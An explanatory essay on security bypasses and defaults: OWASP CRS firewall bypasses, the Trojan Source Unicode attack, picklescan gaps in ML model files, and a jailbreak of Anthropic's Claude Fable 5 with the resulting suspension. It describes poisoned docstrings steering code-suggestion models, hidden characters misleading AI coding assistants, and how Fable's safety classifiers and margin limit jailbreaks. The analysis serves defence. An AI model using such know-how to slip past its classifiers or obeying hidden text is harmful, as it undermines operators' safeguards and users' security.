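Folini calls a bypass of a single rule "more or less daily business", because the firewall is only one layer of defence and the attacker still needs a weakness in the website behind it. Microsoft makes a similar argument about User Account Control. The argument is stronger for web firewalls, since the owner of a website can often repair the weakness, though it does little to reassure an owner who relies on the firewall because the site is too old to repair. To decide which bypasses were urgent, the Core Rule Set team treated a bypass as critical if one input could disable the rules so that a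 second, harmful input went undetected. Almost a dozen of the reported bypasses partly met this definition, because they disabled some of the rules or worked only on certain requests, but none disabled the whole rule set.

The project fixed these partial rule set bypasses in version 4 and in the older versions 3.2 and 3.3. The updates for the two older versions came out on 19 September 2022, 143 days after the bounty began, and the project acknowledged that this was well beyond the usual 90 days. A day later the team had to replace both updates because they contained a new bug. One of the fixes also required a new version of ModSecurity, and many Linux distributions, where operators often get their software, did not pick up the updates.

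### Whether the delay was worth it

In July 2022, the team decided to delay version 4.0 rather than release it with the fixes that were ready and add the rest in 4.1 and 4.2. Co-leader Walter Hop wrote in OWASP CRS's *Update on CRS 4.0 release delay* (2022) that "it feels bad to do a release with a large number of known bypasses". He also thought a major version was the best time to introduce many new protections at once. Operators who didn't want to wait could use the nightly builds, which included fixes as the volunteers finished them.

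At a retreat that autumn, the team thought it had almost finished closing the reports, then ran every attack input against the rules and found that about 50 still got through. Many reports contained several different attacks, and a fix for one had not always stopped the others. For some of the remaining bypasses, the team needed new tools and had to redesign some rules. Folini at times feared the workload would end the project. By February 2023, the team had dealt with all 511 inputs. It chose not to fix five, which it considered too exotic, harmless or out of scope, and left two findings to the makers of the underlying software.

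Folini put the delay at a year, but version 4.0 came out on 14 February 2024, more than 21 months after the first release candidate and a year after the team had worked through the findings. The team spent some of that extra time dealing with the consequences of the fixes. Howe (2023) reports in *CRS version 4.0.0 release candidate 2 available* that new detection rules had caused new false alarms, and that he expected more. False alarms were still turning up in February 2026, when the project corrected a rule that had flagged ordinary French street addresses as attacks (OWASP CRS, *CRS version 4.24.0 released*, 2026).

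The main argument against waiting is that it left operators exposed to the ordinary bypasses in the meantime. They still had version 3, which lacked version 4's new rules for detecting web shells and apparently received only the most urgent fixes. In an invented example, a site faces 100 attacks a month. Version 3 misses 20 of them, a half-fixed version 4 would miss 12, and a fully fixed one, ready a year later, would miss 8. Releasing the half-fixed version at once prevents 96 misses in the first year. The early release is better if the operator then installs the full version as soon as it is ready.

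Waiting is the better choice only if operators don't upgrade twice. If this operator stays on the half-fixed version, the site suffers four extra misses a month, and after another two years waiting would have been better. Core Rule Set operators often upgrade slowly because each large change to the rules can require another round of exclusions. A large number of version 3 installations remained in use after version 4 came out, according to netnea's *The new netnea-CRS-Upgrading-Plugin*, so their operators gained nothing from the full set of fixes.

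The team's decision was easier to defend because the team fixed the most dangerous bypasses in the versions people were already using and delayed only the new release. With 4.0, it announced in *Let CRS 4 be your valentine* (OWASP CRS, 2024) that it would move to monthly releases, so a fix that misses one release no longer has to wait years for the next.

New bypasses have kept appearing. Eight months after version 4.0, the project fixed one that let the main content of some requests past most of the rules in both version 3 and version 4 (OWASP CRS, *CRS versions 4.8.0 and 3.3.7 released*, 2024). In January 2026, OWASP CRS disclosed another, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, in a rule that had contained the flaw since it was introduced. The rule appears to belong to a group that the team added in September 2022 to fix one of the bounty's critical findings.

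## Trojan Source: text hidden in the comments and strings of source code

A web firewall examines the text of a request, but a source code scanner has the harder task of working out what text will do when a computer runs it. Programmers write source code as text, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Comments and string literals are especially hard for scanners. Comments are notes for human readers, which the compiler skips. String literals, or strings, are text that the program handles as data, such as an error message.

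Scanners can reasonably give comments and strings less weight. A comment may describe an attack so that other programmers can avoid it, and a security tool may store a list of malicious commands as strings. A scanner that treated all of this as live code would block many harmless packages.

### Why scanners miss code in comments and strings

Many programming languages let a running program execute a string as code. Programmers use this for page templates, plug-ins and formulas that users type in. When a program assembles the code from several strings or downloads part of it, the finished code doesn't exist until the program runs, so a scanner that reads only the source code finds only pieces of data.

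Comments can also matter if something other than a compiler reads them. *TrojanPuzzle* (2023) tested AI models that suggest code to programmers. It placed insecure code in docstrings, Python's descriptive comments, in files that a model learned from. The model then suggested similar insecure code in places where a program would run it. According to the paper, tools that analyse code without running it may struggle with the parts of a file that never execute. A defender can still search the whole file, but only for text they have thought to look for.

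No scanner can catch every malicious program without blocking some harmless ones. Suppose a perfect scanner existed, and someone wrote a program that ran the scanner on its own code and attacked only if the scanner classified it as harmless. The scanner would be wrong either way, so a perfect scanner can't exist. A scanner can instead block every program it can't classify with certainty, but this causes more false alarms.

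For strings, a cautious operator could block every package that builds code at run time. That would stop this kind of attack but also block the template systems and plug-ins, so it could easily do more harm than leaving the gap open, like the quick fix in the code library example. The operator could instead send these packages to a human reviewer, but that only helps if the reviewer sees the same code that the compiler reads.

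### Code that looks different to the reviewer

Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson, security researchers at the University of Cambridge, showed in *Trojan Source* that the code a reviewer sees can differ from the code a compiler processes. They made the problem public on 1 November 2021. The problem comes from Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters in the world's writing systems. Unicode includes invisible characters that control the direction of text, so that an English name can appear correctly inside a Hebrew or Arabic sentence.

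A text editor usually follows these direction characters when it displays a line, but a compiler usually ignores them and reads the line in its stored order. Most languages reject stray control characters in ordinary code but allow almost any text in comments and strings. An attacker who puts direction characters there can make the screen show a line in a different order from the one the compiler reads.

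A reviewer might then see a check that lets only administrators continue, while the compiler treats the check as part of a comment and skips it. An instruction that appears to be inside a comment might also run. Boucher and Anderson made the attack work in 12 languages, including C, Java, Python, Rust and Go. Only the compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts, already rejected some direction characters, but it accepted others, so the attack still worked.

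A person reading the code on screen misses this attack, but a machine can detect it easily, unlike code that a program assembles from strings. The researchers list nine relevant characters, and a simple search of the file finds them.

### Nineteen suppliers and a 99-day embargo

Boucher and Anderson began reporting the problem to suppliers on 25 July 2021 and kept it secret for 99 days so that the suppliers could prepare. They contacted 19 suppliers of compilers, editors and code hosts (websites where programmers store and review code). All 19 confirmed receiving the report, and nine eventually committed to releasing a patch.

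Many recipients were slow to take the problem seriously. Boucher and Anderson found that suppliers tended to close a report immediately if it didn't resemble a familiar kind of flaw. Reports that named a specific product at risk prompted more action. Of the eleven suppliers with bug bounty programmes, five paid, with an average payment of about $2,250. *Talking Trojan* (2022), a later Light Blue Touchpaper post about the disclosure, describes a "potentially dangerous misalignment of incentives" between commercial bounty programmes and the platforms that coordinate fixes across many suppliers.

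The embargo also gave suppliers a deadline of 1 November. Until then, few attackers were likely to know about the method, so q, the share of attackers who use a bypass, was probably low. After that, any supplier without a defence had a gap that anyone could read about. Secrecy was imperfect, because two recipients of the report experimented with the technique in public during the embargo.

### Errors, warnings and banners

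Rust, a language often used for systems software, had the strictest response. Version 1.56.1 of its compiler, released on the day of the disclosure, rejects by default code with any of the nine characters in comments or strings. The Rust Security Response WG's *Security advisory for rustc (CVE-2021-42574)* (2021) states that the problem is not a flaw in the compiler, but the team added the checks to protect Rust programmers.

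GCC's developers also denied that their compiler, which is widely used for C and other languages, was at fault, but they chose to add a warning. *Implement warning for Unicode bidi override characters* (Polacek, 2021), the record of the change, states, "This is not a compiler bug." By default, GCC 12 warns about a direction character only if its effect isn't ended before the comment or string ends. A properly closed character can't rearrange code outside the comment or string, so a programmer can write an ordinary Hebrew comment without a warning. A stricter setting flags every direction character.

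Code hosts could change what reviewers see. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) announced a banner on any file that contains such text. It tells users they can ignore the warning if they put the characters there intentionally and correctly. Boucher and Anderson report how the LLVM compiler project and Oracle's Java team responded.

| Supplier | Response | Default result |
|---|---|---|
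| Rust | Compiler checks, released on 1 November 2021 | The code doesn't compile |
| GCC | Compiler warning, added for version 12 | The code compiles, with a warning if a direction character is left open |
| LLVM | Check in a separate tool, partly to keep the compiler fast | The compiler gives no warning |
| GitHub | Banner on affected files | The reviewer sees a warning and can continue |
| Java | The team considered it an issue for code editors | The compiler gives no new protection |

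These defaults took effect at different speeds. GitHub's banner reached all its users without an install, while Rust's fix reached only those who upgraded. GCC's developers added their warning in November 2021, but Red Hat (2022), which employs some of them, did not expect GCC 12, the version with the warning, until April 2022. In the meantime, Red Hat offered a script that searches code for the characters, a compensating control for anyone with an older compiler.

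GCC 12 also left out a defence against a related attack, in which two names look the same because one contains a similar letter from another alphabet. A Red Hat engineer built a trial warning but couldn't decide when it should appear. Comparing every name in a program might flag many harmless single-letter names, while comparing only names in the same part of the program might miss attacks. The engineer left the warning out and publicly explained why. Rust already warned about such names but still compiled the code, so even its developers were less strict where harmless and malicious uses are harder to tell apart.

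### What a strict default costs

On 17 October 2021, two weeks before releasing its compiler checks, the Rust team searched every version of every package published on crates.io, Rust's public package library, for signs that someone had already used the attack. Only five packages contained the characters, and none used them maliciously. This suggests that a strict default would cause few false alarms, since at most five published packages would have triggered one.

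The search didn't cover private code, where teams that write comments in Arabic or Hebrew may use the characters more often. But a false alarm is easy to resolve, because Rust's error message includes an escape sequence, a visible code that the programmer can use in place of the invisible character. Blocking is the better choice even if most blocked code is harmless, since false alarms are few and quick to fix and an attack could be serious.

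A much larger search also found few matches. At the researchers' request, GitHub searched more than a billion public commits (recorded changes to code) from January to mid-October 2021 for direction characters left open in comments and strings. It found them in 7,444 commits. Boucher and Anderson judged 98.8% of the results to be false positives.

Most of the alarms were false because attacks were so rare, as in the code library example. The search flagged fewer than one in 130,000 harmless commits, so a compiler that rejected every match would inconvenience very few programmers. Boucher and Anderson also suspected that faulty developer tools had inserted most of the harmless characters, and expected the tools' makers to fix them.

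GCC's developers found false alarms after they had written the warning. In November 2021, Bergmann (2021) asked on GCC's mailing list why the warning covered escape sequences, the visible codes that Rust recommends as the safe alternative. LibreOffice, a free office suite, used them correctly, but the warning stopped it from building, presumably because the project treats warnings as errors. Polacek (2022) called this "overzealous" and proposed leaving escape sequences out of the default check, since he knew of no editor that turns them into invisible characters. Users could still turn on the check for escape sequences.

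Other projects reduced false alarms by exempting some files. A few days after the disclosure, Johannes Schindelin, a developer of the version-control program Git, proposed an automatic check of Git's own source code. The check skipped translation files, where right-to-left languages are normal (Schindelin, 2021). Git was then close to a release, when developers usually avoid extra changes. Schindelin admitted that the check was "not exactly" suitable for that stage but wrote, "I want us to be safe." Adding such a check late is low-risk because it doesn't change how Git works for its users.

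Narrow rules can leave gaps as well. On the day Rust released its fix, Wilk (2021) asked on a security mailing list whether the patch intentionally left out some of the characters that Unicode classifies as direction controls. The nine characters that Rust rejects are the nine that Boucher and Anderson list as relevant to their attack, so the omission may not matter. After the disclosure, though, open-source contributors suggested a variant that uses a different kind of invisible character to keep a comment from ending where it appears to end.

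### Whose job the fix was

Russ Cox, then the technical lead of Google's Go language, thought compilers were the wrong place for a fix. In *On “Trojan Source” Attacks* (2021), he argues that many other programs also act on text files with comments or strings, including the tools that read build settings. Rust's new compiler checks, for example, apparently didn't cover a Rust package's configuration file. Changing every such program would be endless work. Programmers use far fewer editors and code review websites, so he would make suspicious characters visible there.

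Cox also denied that the attack was new, linking to similar examples in Go from 2017, Rust from 2018, C++ from 2019 and Ruby from 2020. Boucher and Anderson acknowledge an earlier report to the Go project about a similar technique, which didn't lead to a patch. The broader idea dates back to at least 2010, when *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* discussed text that only looks like a comment and recommended reformatting code before review. Some projects therefore had a known gap for years before the publicity of 2021, though that doesn't settle who should fix it.

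Boucher and Anderson want compilers to block the attack by default, though they accept that editors and code hosts should help. A compiler can protect programmers whatever editor they use, including those who paste code from a website without reviewing it. They also point out that many C compilers already warn about a notoriously unsafe function, even though using it is the programmer's mistake.

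Cox is right that there are fewer display tools, but they don't all behave alike. When Boucher and Anderson tested editors and code hosts on three operating systems, some displayed the deceptive version and others revealed the hidden characters. The editor Vim already showed them as codes on Mac and Linux. Cox suggested that any editor that colours comments differently from code would expose the paper's examples, but Boucher and Anderson found that the colours were only sometimes unusual, and expected most developers not to notice.

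Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools, gives some support to the Java team's position. It points out that many Java tools analyse the compiled program, where the real instructions are visible. This helps a company that runs such tools, but not a volunteer who reads a proposed change in a browser and approves it.

The two kinds of fix work better together. In a hypothetical example, 40% of projects use a compiler without the check, and 30% of reviewers ignore the banner. If the two failures are independent, only 12% of attacks get past both. In practice, the share would probably be higher, since teams that don't update their compilers may also be more likely to ignore warnings.

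Cox is right that a compiler check can't catch every deceptive change and may give some users false confidence, but neither is a strong reason to leave out a check that takes little effort to add and is rarely wrong. His argument is stronger as a reason to fix review tools first, because the deception happens on the screen and a code host can protect all its users at once. A supplier that refers the problem to editors leaves its users exposed until the editors change. Boucher and Anderson therefore advise organisations to find out what each of their suppliers has done, press those that have done too little, and cover the remaining gaps by other means.

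Even the severity ratings differed. A copy of the entry in the US national vulnerability database, *CVE-2021-42574* (2021), scores the problem 8.3 out of 10, or High. AlmaLinux (2021), a Linux distributor, rated its update for Rust "moderate". Debian, another distributor, marks the problem in the Rust compiler as "unimportant", and its *CVE-2021-42574* page lists the compiler in one older release as still vulnerable. A rule that blocks release for every High flaw would therefore give different results depending on whose rating a team used.

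The official vulnerability entry names the Unicode specification rather than any compiler. According to the copy in Vulners' *UB:CVE-2021-42574*, the Unicode Consortium responded that it had already documented this class of problem and that its rules let software display program text more safely. A later proposal to the Consortium called for a task force to write guidance for compilers, editors and code-checking tools.

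### Evidence of real attacks

Boucher and Anderson cite malware from before 2021 that used direction characters to disguise the type of an email attachment or the name of a system service. There is much less evidence that attackers used them in source code. The 1.2% of GitHub results that weren't false positives included a security tool with an example of the trick it looks for, and some deliberately hard-to-read JavaScript, which the researchers did not consider necessarily malicious. Rust's search found no attacks.

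Both searches ended in October 2021, before the method became widely known, so they can't show how often attackers have used it since. Cox suggests that attackers may not need the trick, because people who accept code from strangers seldom read it closely. In an earlier attack on the JavaScript package event-stream, the makers of the targeted app missed the malicious code, which was in a compressed file. A simple search can also find direction characters, so they are a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

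The threat has since widened because AI models now read source code too. In May 2025, GitHub (2025) began warning about hidden Unicode text more generally, explaining that it can make code appear one way and be interpreted another way, "especially by AI". A compiler skips comments, but an AI coding assistant may read them and act on them. As with the old weaknesses in User Account Control, a change elsewhere can make a gap more dangerous than when developers first judged it.

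*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) lists Trojan Source as a threat to AI coding tools. Some of these tools ask a person to approve a command before running it with administrator rights, and hidden characters could make the displayed command differ from the one that runs. Rust's strict default would not help here, because running the command may not involve a compiler. The approval prompt would have to reveal the characters or reject the command.

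## Scanners for machine-learning model files: each bypass treated as a vulnerability

Rust's developers could block Trojan Source by rejecting nine characters. Scanners for machine-learning model files need a much longer blocklist, and their developers never know whether it is complete. People share trained AI models, which consist mainly of numbers called weights, as files on websites such as Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. Some of these files can run code on the computer that opens them. picklescan, a free program that looks for such code, had 63 recorded vulnerabilities by late September 2026, according to Snyk's *picklescan*. Most appear to be bypasses. picklescan's maintainers treat each bypass as a vulnerability to fix, whereas Microsoft by default doesn't patch bypasses of features such as User Account Control.

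### Why opening a model file can run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. As Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains, a pickle file is essentially a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can import functions from software libraries and call them, which a legitimate model may need to reassemble its parts. But an attacker can make the file call a function that runs the attacker's commands as soon as someone loads the model. *Beyond F1* (2026), a comparison of model scanners, points out that pickle allows this by design and that Python's documentation warns about it.

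A scanner can read a pickle file's instructions without running them. picklescan identifies the functions a file would import and checks them against a list of dangerous ones. According to its PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, a scan can find malware, find no malware, or fail. Hugging Face once had its own version of the tool but now contributes to picklescan.

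### Forbidden lists and permitted lists

A forbidden list depends on its maintainers knowing every function that could do harm, because an attacker needs only one that they overlooked. Python and its libraries contain a huge number of functions, some of which can run commands indirectly, and new versions add more. Incomplete forbidden lists have their own entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and GCVE's *CWE-184* links 451 vulnerabilities to it.

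CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the scanner picklescan had missed. Zanki, who wrote up the findings, called blocklists "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change.

A scanner that uses a permitted list flags every function that its maintainers haven't approved. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) recommends this approach. Trail of Bits makes Fickling, a scanner that can also enforce a permitted list while a file loads. This approach may flag legitimate models, because they use many functions that may not be on the list.

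Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, measured this cost by running three scanners on 706 harmless files and nine attack files.

| Scanner | Type of list | Scans completed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly forbidden | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| picklescan | Both | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | Permitted | 98.3% | 99.6% |

These files were probably harder than usual, because Hugging Face's scan had produced no valid result for 685 of the harmless ones and had marked the other 21 unsafe. Fickling's default list also permits only a few of Python's built-in functions, and a user could add those that common models need. But users have no reason to look closely at any alarm from a scanner that flags nearly every harmless file.

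A longer permitted list can't remove all the false alarms, because some functions are useful to both honest developers and attackers. Most of the 21 files that Hugging Face had marked unsafe were harmless versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models that rely on one such function. Qin and colleagues also describe PickleBall, a loader that runs only permitted functions. It refused to load 51 of 252 harmless models, including 36 of 51 YOLO models.

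Fickling's forbidden list had the same kind of gap. A December 2025 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes how a missing entry led Fickling to rate harmful files "LIKELY_SAFE".

Qin and colleagues propose judging a function by how the file uses it. Their scanner, DITTO, traces what the file would do with each function that isn't on a permitted list, then asks an AI model whether this is a normal part of loading a model. In a test on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, it missed no attacks and flagged 0.7% of the harmless files. With only 92 malicious files, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, and attackers who study DITTO may evade it more often. Attackers also write the material that the AI model judges, so they may find ways to mislead it.

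### More than 50 numbered bypasses

A CVE record gives a publicly known vulnerability a number so that security teams can refer to the same flaw. By 2 September 2026, picklescan had 58 CVE records dating from 2025 or later, with an average severity of 7.8 out of 10, according to *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*. Snyk's total is higher, at 63, probably because some of the project's advisories have no CVE number.

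In most of the records, picklescan reports no problem and the attacker's code runs when someone loads the file. A July 2026 list titled *picklescan* shows the 30 newest records, 28 of which score 8.1 (High). A few others score higher, including one for a bypass that defeated the entire forbidden list and scored 10, the maximum, according to stack.watch's *Picklescan Mmaitre314 Picklescan*.

These scores mostly reflect the harm that a malicious file can do once somebody loads it, which would be the same if picklescan didn't exist. They suit a company whose computers automatically load every file that picklescan passes. For someone who only loads models from publishers they trust, a bypass matters much less. Nearly all of the scores are also the same, so they are little help in deciding what to fix first.

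The maintainers still have good reasons to fix every bypass. Adding a function to the forbidden list is usually quick, and it causes few false alarms if legitimate models seldom use that function. Pickle runs code by design, so there is no underlying flaw for someone else to patch, as there is with a web firewall.

In three cases with clear dates, the fix came out shortly before the advisory. The release dates in the table are from Snyk's pages, including *picklescan vulnerabilities*, and the advisory dates are from GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) and *GHSA-r8g5-cgf2-4m4m* (2025) and Snyk's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs Affecting picklescan package* (2026).

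| Fix released | Advisory or disclosure | CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August 2025 | 12 August 2025 | 17 June 2026 |
| 26 December 2025 | 29 December 2025 | 4 July 2026 |
| 16 February 2026 | 18 February 2026 | None listed by Snyk |

Users therefore had two or three days to update before the announcement, although anyone following the project's public code could have noticed the change earlier. The gaps were much older. In February 2026, Sonatype (2026) recorded a critical flaw that affects versions at least as far back as 0.0.10. The project had already reached version 0.0.17 by September 2024.

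CVE numbers often came much later than the fixes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71360* (2026) gives a publication date of 4 July 2026 for a bypass that the maintainers had fixed in August 2025. A company that relied only on CVE records to decide when to update would have kept using the faulty version for ten more months. The delay also distorts yearly totals. stack.watch counts 15 records for 2026 up to 21 June and seven for 2025, but nine of those 15 are for flaws fixed in 2025.

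picklescan remained in use throughout. DepScope's *picklescan* shows about 17,500 downloads a week in early March 2026, and Hugging Face was still using it in October, according to Qin and colleagues. That was reasonable, since a scanner with gaps still catches attackers who use functions on its list. None of the 58 CVE records appears in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. But 54 of them have a publicly available exploit, and the two models that ReversingLabs found show that some attackers do get files past the scanner.

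A scanner's lack of listed vulnerabilities can be misleading. In January 2026, Snyk listed no known vulnerabilities in the newly released picklescan 1.0.0. By late September, it listed six for that version, five of them rated High. Version 1.0.4 still has none listed almost seven months after its release. Yet when Qin and colleagues tested the latest version available to them, it couldn't scan any of seven attack files from earlier research. A failed scan is less dangerous than a false "safe" result, as long as the user doesn't load the file anyway.

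### Hugging Face labels files and leaves the decision to users

Hugging Face displays the functions that each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. It tells users that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that checking a file is their responsibility. It also suggests that users load models only from people they trust and look for a digital signature, which confirms who uploaded a file but not that the file is safe.

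If a scan finds an unsafe file, the site shows a warning and advises the owner to remove the file, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The page doesn't mention blocking downloads. A file without a badge may be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. Users can evidently download files in either state. Qin and colleagues looked at 9,544 pickle-based files from popular repositories, the project pages that hold a model's files, and found these labels:

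| Hugging Face's result | Files | Highest monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 7.2 million |
| Caution | 2,998 | 1.5 million |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.6 million |
| No valid result | 685 | 2.6 million |

The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Blocking those files would have cut off honest users and stopped no attacks. But the sample covers only repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and an attacker's new upload is more likely to be obscure. Hugging Face also shows results from outside companies, including JFrog. Its *Third-party scanner* notes that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

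Companies that want a block can add their own. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* describes a rule that refuses any model Hugging Face hasn't marked safe. Applied file by file to this sample, the rule would refuse 3,704 files, or 39%. A bank that uses a handful of models could review the refused files by hand. Hugging Face would find that much harder with millions of models, so labelling files instead of blocking them makes more sense for the site than for the bank.

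### Whether a clean label makes people careless

People seem to trust words such as "safe". *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that security claims in documentation and the names of settings strongly influenced how safe they felt. It also found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let an attacker run code, in tools that advertised secure loading. Some were in a setting called "safe mode". The practitioners' trust was therefore partly misplaced, but a survey of how safe people felt can't establish whether they also took fewer precautions.

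Some evidence comes from a neighbouring field, where the service *Am I Infected?* has checked home devices for infections for about 100,000 users. Its front page warns that it can miss infections, but *Am I Infected?* (2025) reports that eight users still misunderstood what the test covered and felt falsely reassured. That is a small number, but it includes only those who revealed the misunderstanding.

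A label can make people less careful and still prevent more harm than it causes. Let m again be the miss rate, and suppose nobody loads a flagged file. If the share of people who load files without precautions rises from c to c′ because of the label, the label still reduces harm as long as:

m × c′ < c

With a miss rate of 20%, careless loading would have to become five times as common before the label's harm outweighed its benefit. Against a bypass that works 95% of the time, an increase of just over 5% would be enough. The label is therefore most likely to do more harm than good when an attacker has a reliable bypass. Picklescan reports "Scan did not find malware", which at least doesn't imply that the file is harmless, as "safe" does.

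### Safetensors removes the code

Hugging Face developed safetensors, an alternative format that stores a model's weights as plain data. A safetensors file has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so a scanner doesn't need a list of dangerous functions. Trail of Bits has audited the format. Switching to safetensors removes a risk for anyone who only needs the weights, while picklescan's maintainers can only reduce that risk one function at a time.

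New models have largely moved away from pickle. Qin and colleagues found it in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3%) created between July 2025 and June 2026. But at the start of 2025, most models on Hugging Face still used unsafe formats, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). *PickleBall* (2025) reports that downloads of repositories containing pickle files were still rising. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors versions had 1.7 billion downloads a month, although many users may have downloaded only the safetensors copy.

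Pickle persists partly because it can save almost any Python object, while safetensors holds only weights, so users of a safetensors file must get the model's code elsewhere. Pickle has also long been the default format for PyTorch, one of the most popular tools for building models. Owners who convert a model often keep the pickle version so that older software still works. Hugging Face has a tool that converts models and asks their owners to approve the result, but *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* found that developers weren't accepting these requests. The paper advises owners to delete the old files, since an attacker can still use them and somebody may load one by accident.

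Changing the format of a model's weights doesn't make the rest of its repository safe. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported three vulnerabilities in diffusers, Hugging Face's software for image-generating models. The vulnerabilities let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite a safeguard against custom code.

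Attackers can also hide malware in a format that holds only data. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of nearly 3.3 million public repositories that found five malicious models in GGUF, a data format for running language models on personal computers. People had downloaded them 2,428 times, though a download doesn't prove that the malware ran. In the main campaign, the attacker made the model display a command that would unpack the hidden program, and relied on someone to run that command. Loading the model didn't start the program by itself.

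## Claude Fable 5: a narrow bypass, a government order and a severity scale

Picklescan stayed in use while researchers reported dozens of ways to bypass it. By contrast, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, three days after its public release, after learning of a single jailbreak (unusual prompting that bypasses a model's safeguards). Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, and it returned 19 days later.

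Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because weaker models could produce the same results. At the time, neither the company nor the government had an agreed scale for judging that claim. Anthropic published a draft scale shortly after the model returned, and an industry group released a similar one in November 2026.

### From launch to suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only a few trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work under the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it much stronger safeguards. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of researchers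 and engineers working on those safeguards.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

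The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

An export control was an odd response to a jailbreak, which works equally well for Americans. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users could already use its strong cyber abilities without a jailbreak. The government may therefore have been worried about who could use the underlying model, as well as about the reported jailbreak.

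On 26 June, the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

### Four classes of cyber use

Fable's safeguards include security classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Many cyber skills are dual use, meaning that they help both attackers and defenders, so a classifier that blocked the whole subject would block defenders too. After Fable's return, Anthropic published the four classes that the classifiers are meant to separate.

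| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
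| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow, with some false alarms |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, or that could do severe harm. High-risk dual-use activities are harder to judge because security professionals do them every day. Legitimate work differs from criminal work in who does it and whether the system's owner has agreed to it. A classifier usually can't determine either from the text of a request.

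Finding vulnerabilities is classed as high-risk or low-risk depending on what other models can do. If a competitor releases a better model, a task can move from high-risk to low-risk without any change in Fable. The distinction is also hard for the classifier to apply, because when a user asks Fable to check some code, nobody yet knows how hard the code's flaws are to find. The classifier can examine Fable's answer as well, but it would still have to estimate whether another model would have found the same flaw.

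### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls these the safety margin, and it made Fable's margin much larger than any earlier model's. A larger margin catches more harmful requests that look innocent and limits what a jailbreak can achieve.

Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 for how dangerous it looks, with ambiguous requests scoring at least 0.5 and clearly harmful ones at least 0.8. It blocks requests that score 0.5 or more, or 0.3 or more if it has a safety margin. An attacker then finds a wording that lowers any request's score by 0.2. Without the margin, many ambiguous requests get through. With it, they still score at least 0.3 and are blocked, and the attacker only gets through requests that originally scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which were probably harmless anyway. To get a clearly harmful request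 through, the attacker would need a wording that lowers the score by more than 0.5, instead of more than 0.3.

Anthropic ranks jailbreaks by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak reaches the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them. When Fable returned, Anthropic considered every jailbreak reported by then minor and knew of no universal one.

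The margin helps only if the jailbreak changes the score by a limited amount. A harmful request that looks entirely innocent would pass a classifier with any practical margin. Anthropic therefore also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. It also requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it admits is a real drawback with those customers.

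The margin causes false alarms for users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters at launch "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model" and gave the question "What is protein?" as an example. Anthropic can narrow the margin once it has better classifiers, as it did for biology in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that the classifier now triggers on many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

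### Whether the jailbreak was minor

Anthropic objected on the day of the order. It had reviewed a demonstration that identified a few simple, already known vulnerabilities, and it found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. During the suspension, it tested more models. Several that were less capable than Fable, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

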